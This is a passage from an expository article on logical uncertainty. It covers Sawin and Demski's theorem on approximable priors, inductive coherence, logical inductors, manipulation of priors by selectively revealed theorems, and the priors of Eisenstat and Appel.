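Sawin and Demski's theorem has mostly been used to rule out the prior of Hutter and his co-authors, as in Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same example to show that requiring a computable method excludes serious proposals, even though the requirement may seem obvious. By the theorem, an approximable prior that converges on every true Π1 sentence must give some true Π2 sentence of arithmetic probability 0. Hutter's prior satisfies the full Gaifman condition, so it gives no true Π2 sentence probability 0 and therefore cannot be approximable. Tarski's theorem would have been enough to show this. Sawin and Demski's result matters more for priors that aim only at the Π1 sentences.

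Readers in an online discussion asked whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved the theorem in 1982. They had in mind the result that a certain consistent Π2 sentence has probability 0 under every definable prior. A prior is definable if a formula of arithmetic can define its values for simple observations. The Π2 sentence describes an empirical matter, like the colours of the ravens. If all the sentences of pure arithmetic are numbered, H is the hypothesis that raven n is black exactly when sentence n is true.

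No formula of arithmetic defines truth, so H has to be stated as rules about colours. A computer can check the correct colour for the simplest sentences. The raven for "not φ" is black exactly when the raven for φ isn't, and the raven for "φ and ψ" is black exactly when both of theirs are. The raven for a universal sentence is black exactly when the ravens for all its instances are. Only one colouring obeys all these rules. If a definable prior gave H positive probability, a sentence φ would be true exactly when "H, and the raven for φ is black" had positive probability. This would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So every definable prior gives H probability 0, and someone using such a prior could never learn that the ravens follow this pattern.

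Sawin and Demski's result is probably not a special case of this one, as readers who compared the two also thought. H is a single sentence about ravens that defeats every definable prior, whereas D is a sentence of pure arithmetic that depends on the prior's program. Gaifman and Snir also assume certainty about every truth of pure arithmetic, so in their setting no true Π2 sentence of arithmetic can have probability 0.

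Another remark in their paper comes closer. They use the arithmetical hierarchy to show how complex a probability function must be if it is right about all sentences with a given number of alternating quantifiers. With two quantifiers, no approximable function can give every true Σ2 sentence a probability above 1/2 and every false one a probability below 1/2. Step 4 of the proof uses essentially the same fact. Sawin and Demski's contribution was to start from certainty about Π1 sentences alone and derive false beliefs one level higher in the hierarchy.

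### What can be given up

Giving up approximability would make the rest possible. A program with an oracle for the halting problem, which correctly answers whether any given program eventually stops, could settle every Π1 sentence, because a search for a counterexample either stops or runs forever. The program could then add all the true Π1 sentences to PA and run Demski's process from there. Gaifman and Snir found the same kind of tradeoff for definable priors, which can always be made less dogmatic, but the result is more complex. The oracle doesn't exist, so this option is of little use to anyone who wants to build a reasoner.

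Weakening coherence looks more promising at first. The usual defence of coherence is that incoherent probabilities lead to bets that lose money whatever happens, but a bet on an undecidable sentence may never pay out. One could therefore let P(φ) and P(not φ) add up to less than 1, with the gap representing bets that nobody can settle. At the 2013 workshop, Marcello Herreshoff proposed an extreme version that samples only Π1 sentences. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, so the process rejects those and ends up with exactly the true ones. More complex sentences that the true Π1 sentences leave undecided get no probability.

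Gaps alone don't solve the problem. Let E be a Σ2 sentence equivalent to "there is an N such that M_n(E) ≤ 1 − 1/N for every n ≥ N". If E were true, step 1 of the proof would give it probability 1, but the guesses M_n(E) would eventually stay at or below 1 − 1/N for some fixed N, so they couldn't converge to 1. So E is false, and since the guesses converge, they must converge to 1. This argument doesn't use the rule about negations. If the guesses converge for every Σ2 sentence and an existential sentence is at least as probable as each of its instances, certainty about every true Π1 sentence leads to certainty about a false Σ2 sentence. Herreshoff's proposal avoids this only because no program's guesses converge to its verdicts on all Σ2 sentences.

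A program can also give up convergence. At stage n, it could take the first n Π1 sentences, discard those for which it has found a counterexample or a contradiction, and add the rest to PA. It would then spread probability over whichever ways of settling the other sentences still look consistent. Each true Π1 sentence eventually stays in the theory for good, and each false one eventually drops out. In the limit, the guesses also respect the laws of probability. But the guesses for G never settle. If they stayed low or stayed high from some stage on, the argument about G would lead to the same contradiction as before, so they must reach 2/3 or more infinitely often and 1/3 or less infinitely often. G is therefore false, since it requires the guesses to stay low from some stage on, yet the program keeps returning to believing it.

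The remaining choice is to give up certainty, as Demski's prior does. Some of the desiderata that Garrabrant and colleagues collect favour this. Under their non-dogmatism requirement, a reasoner shouldn't hold extreme beliefs about mathematics without a proof. This extends Cromwell's law, the statistician's rule against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 to anything short of a logical truth. So a reasoner that starts from PA alone should never become fully certain that PA is consistent, however many potential proofs of a contradiction it has checked. The requirement is a good reason to stop at 99.9% but not at 2/3, and every coherent, approximable prior must stop at 2/3 or lower for some true Π1 sentence.

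## What do later methods learn from instances?

The impossibility results concern belief in the universal sentence after unlimited computing time, not belief in an instance that nobody has checked yet. If φ(n) takes a year to check and the earlier instances all held, a good reasoner should be able to expect φ(n) to hold without waiting for the check to finish. Coherence in the limit doesn't require this. A program could give φ(n) probability 0.01 until it finishes the check and then switch to 1, and its guesses would still converge to a coherent prior. In 2016, MIRI researchers proposed conditions on the guesses a program makes along the way.

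### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if one program can write them out in order, reaching the nth within a time polynomial in n. The instances of any Π1 sentence form such a sequence, because an instance is easy to write down even when it is hard to check. A program with guesses M_n is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

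1. The guess M_n for a contradiction tends to 0.
2. If a sequence φ_n is quickly computable and PA proves that each sentence in it implies the next, then M_n(φ_n) converges.
3. If φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n are quickly computable and PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of the three is true, then M_n(φ_n) + M_n(ψ_n) + M_n(χ_n) tends to 1.

The second and third conditions apply to the nth sentence at stage n, so a program can't meet them by waiting for proofs that take far longer to find.

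Suppose every φ_n is a theorem, and let ψ_n and χ_n be contradictions. Exactly one of the three sentences is then true, so the values M_n assigns to them add up to 1 in the limit. The values for the contradictions tend to 0, so M_n(φ_n) tends to 1. PA proves each instance of a true Π1 sentence, so belief in the nth instance at stage n tends to 1, even if PA can't prove the universal sentence.

The paper's algorithm uses the version of Demski's random theories that samples programs instead of single sentences. At stage n, it starts with the first n axioms, draws about 2^n random programs, and runs each for 2^n steps, treating the output as a list of claims. It accepts the new claims if no proof of length up to 2^n reveals a conflict with those already accepted. M_n(φ) is the probability that φ is among the accepted claims at the end of the stage.

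This works for instances because one short program can print φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... As n grows, the sample becomes almost certain to include that program. Everything it prints is a theorem, so only false claims accepted earlier could keep it out, and longer searches for contradictions remove those claims. If PA can't prove the universal sentence, its probability still stops short of 1, as in Demski's prior.

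Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to give a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being 7. The three conditions concern logical relations that PA can prove, such as "exactly one of these is true", and don't require a program to learn that a property holds for one number in ten.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces the list of conditions with a single criterion that also covers frequencies. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to how an agent should assign probabilities to statements about an unfamiliar program before it has a proof.

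The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents on day n means P_n(φ) = 0.75. A slow process publishes theorems, and by day n it might, for example, have published every theorem with a PA proof of at most n characters. Traders see the prices and decide how much to buy or sell.

The paper values a trader's shares under every assignment of truth values that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed bound while its possible gains grow without limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Its possible losses would end when the theorem was published, and after that it would gain 50 cents a day.

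A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit using a strategy generated by a polynomial-time program. The paper proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that publishes theorems. The algorithm simulates more and more traders and finds prices at which their combined trades can't make unlimited gains. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if each trader's orders change continuously with prices.

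### "PA is consistent" in the market

Let U be the statement that PA is consistent, and let φ(n) be the statement that no proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms has n or fewer symbols. U is true, and PA proves every φ(n) but not U.

If φ_n is a quickly computable sequence of theorems, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1, a result called "provability induction". Suppose instead that the price of φ_n on day n fell below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy a share on one such day, wait until the process published φ_n, and collect at least 10 cents in profit. By repeating this, it could make unlimited profits without ever risking more than a dollar.

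A logical inductor can learn such statements long before anyone could check them. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, "no contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" is also easy to write down, so its price on day n tends to 1. The paper proves a similar result for programs that never halt. For any such program, the price of "this program halts within f(n) steps" on day n tends to 0. If a Π1 sentence is true, a program that searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one will never halt, so a logical inductor learns not to expect a counterexample within any computable bound.

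The calibration theorem covers sequences that mix true and false sentences. If the price of the nth sentence on day n is near 80 cents infinitely often, and the proportion of true sentences among those converges, the limit is near 80%. A related theorem gives the 10% estimate for distant digits of π, if no efficient method predicts them better. Both theorems require PA to prove or refute every sentence in the sequence, so they apply to instances but not to a list of universal sentences that PA can't settle.

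The non-dogmatism theorem applies to U itself. By this theorem, the limiting price P_∞(φ) is less than 1 if PA doesn't prove φ, and greater than 0 if PA doesn't refute φ. PA neither proves nor refutes U, so belief in U converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The reason is that a trader with one dollar could buy one share in "not U" for 50 cents when the price drops below 1/2, another for 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect unlimited shares for a dollar. No published theorem ever refutes "not U", so each share might still be worth $1, and the trader would exploit the market. The price of "not U" therefore can't tend to 0, so the price of U can't tend to 1.

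The paper also gives a lower bound of C × 2^−κ on the gap below 1, where C is a fixed positive constant and κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The gap can be much larger, since the ceiling of 2/3 for some true Π1 sentence applies to these prices too.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm gives up "Gaifman inductivity", their name for becoming increasingly certain of a universal statement from its instances. But someone who trusts PA on other grounds can condition the prices on U. This produces a logical inductor for PA with U as an extra axiom, and its price for U tends to 1.

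A logical inductor also handles some false universal sentences better than a program that believes each one until it finds a counterexample. If a quickly computable list contains only inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is consistent" on day n tends to 0, even if the shortest contradictions are much too long to find by then. This holds only for sequences in the limit. The theorems guarantee nothing about a single conjecture on a particular day, since one could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor.

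### Misleading choices of theorems

A simpler design would fix a computable prior at the start and condition it on each newly proved theorem. No computable prior is coherent, so it would have to start with weaker rules, such as those for "and", "or" and "not". Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can manipulate such a prior without stating a falsehood.

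The simplest version of the argument is mainly Garrabrant's. It assumes that a program can calculate P, that P satisfies the rules for the connectives, and that no theorem has probability 0 under P. Let U be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Some theorem t has P(t | U) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a conditional probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence one below 1/2, so a program could separate the two sets, which is impossible.
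2. "U implies t" is a theorem, because t is. Conditioning on it removes the cases in which U is true and t is false, which hold at least half of U's probability.
3. All the cases in which U is false remain, so the odds of U fall by at least half.

If U starts with probability 0.8, its odds are 4 to 1, and three such theorems lower its probability to 1/3 or less. Theorems of the form "not U implies t" can raise it again in the same way. Confirming a million instances of U beforehand does not prevent these changes, as long as U's probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

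The post compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, which may reduce someone's belief in the axiom of choice. The paradox is a theorem, proved using the axiom, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. A mathematician who has seen only the strange consequences of an axiom may doubt it too much.

Conditioning on "t is provable" instead of t doesn't solve the problem. Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about reasoners who mislead themselves by the order in which they look for proofs. A later sketch, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, suggests that manipulation is fairly easy, since it can also work with theorems that shift the odds by less than half.

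### Treating theorems as announcements

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that resists this manipulation. It uses the random process of Demski's 2012 prior, but checks only for contradictions in propositional logic. Each sentence x has a positive probability μ(x) of coming up in a draw. Eisenstat interprets the resulting sequence as the order in which facts are announced. When someone proves t as their nth theorem, the prior is conditioned on "the nth announcement is t", which is a stronger statement than "t is true".

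Because x could always be the next announcement, its probability can't fall below μ(x) until the announcements settle x. For the same reason, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). Beliefs converge, and the limit doesn't depend on the order of the announcements. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent. A program can compute the prior to any accuracy.

The bound that prevents manipulation also prevents certainty about U if PA can't settle it. Belief in U then never exceeds 1 − μ(not U), however many instances are announced. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the bound gives most sentences little protection. The values of μ add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a μ above 1%. For any other sentence, the bound still allows someone to swing belief between 1% and 99%.

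Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) approach a similar question from philosophy in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They start from Hilary Putnam's demands that an inductive logic be able to express scientific hypotheses and that its probabilities be accessible. The paper shows that the Gaifman condition follows from the usual rules of probability if every possible world contains only the named individuals, such as the ordinary numbers. They therefore drop that assumption and require only coherence with PA.

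Approximable priors of this kind exist, but Mercier and colleagues find them unsatisfactory because nobody can tell how close a guess is to its limit. For finite reasoners, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results about limits, but they usually know something about how fast their estimates converge. The same criticism applies to logical inductors, whose theorems give no useful rate of convergence.

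Mercier and colleagues leave open how to define a computable prior that learns logically. They suggest requiring only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Eisenstat's prior, which they don't cite, seems to meet this requirement. Once A and "A implies B" have been announced, "not B" can never be announced, so B has probability 1.

### Learning to trust a program

Eisenstat's prior still lacks a good way to generalise from instances. The logic of connectives doesn't link "for every n, φ(n)" to φ(7), so confirming φ(0) to φ(6) does little to raise the probability that the prior assigns to φ(7). Appel (2018) tried to add this ability in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. Appel wrote that if a program has printed many sentences that turned out to be true, "we should boost our probability assigned to the rest of them".

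Sampling programs that print lists, as the inductive coherence algorithm does, would make it impossible to calculate the prior to a known accuracy in a known time. A program might print x only after an extremely long run, and nobody could know in advance how long to wait. Appel's programs instead read a list of sentences and accept or reject it within a time limit. For example, a program might reject any list that contains "not φ(n)" for some n.

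The process keeps a pool of programs that have accepted everything announced so far. It draws a sentence x and runs each program to check whether x or "not x" could come next. It removes programs that run out of time or reject both. It then picks x or "not x" at random, in proportion to the total weight of the programs that favour each, and removes the programs that favoured the other. As theorems arrive, programs that reject them drop out, while those that describe a lasting pattern remain. Belief in the next instance can therefore rise even if the prior gives the whole infinite list zero probability.

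Appel said this algorithm "probably has" certain properties but didn't prove them, and soon found a difficulty. Some useful constraints can reach a point where x and "not x" would each violate them. The prior then predicts that such a constraint will eventually fail, even if it has always held so far.

Even if the method works as Appel hoped, it would not make U certain when PA can neither prove nor refute U. A program that rejects any list containing U accepts every list of PA's theorems, and so does one that rejects any list containing "not U". No list of theorems can therefore remove either program from the pool, however many instances of U it contains.
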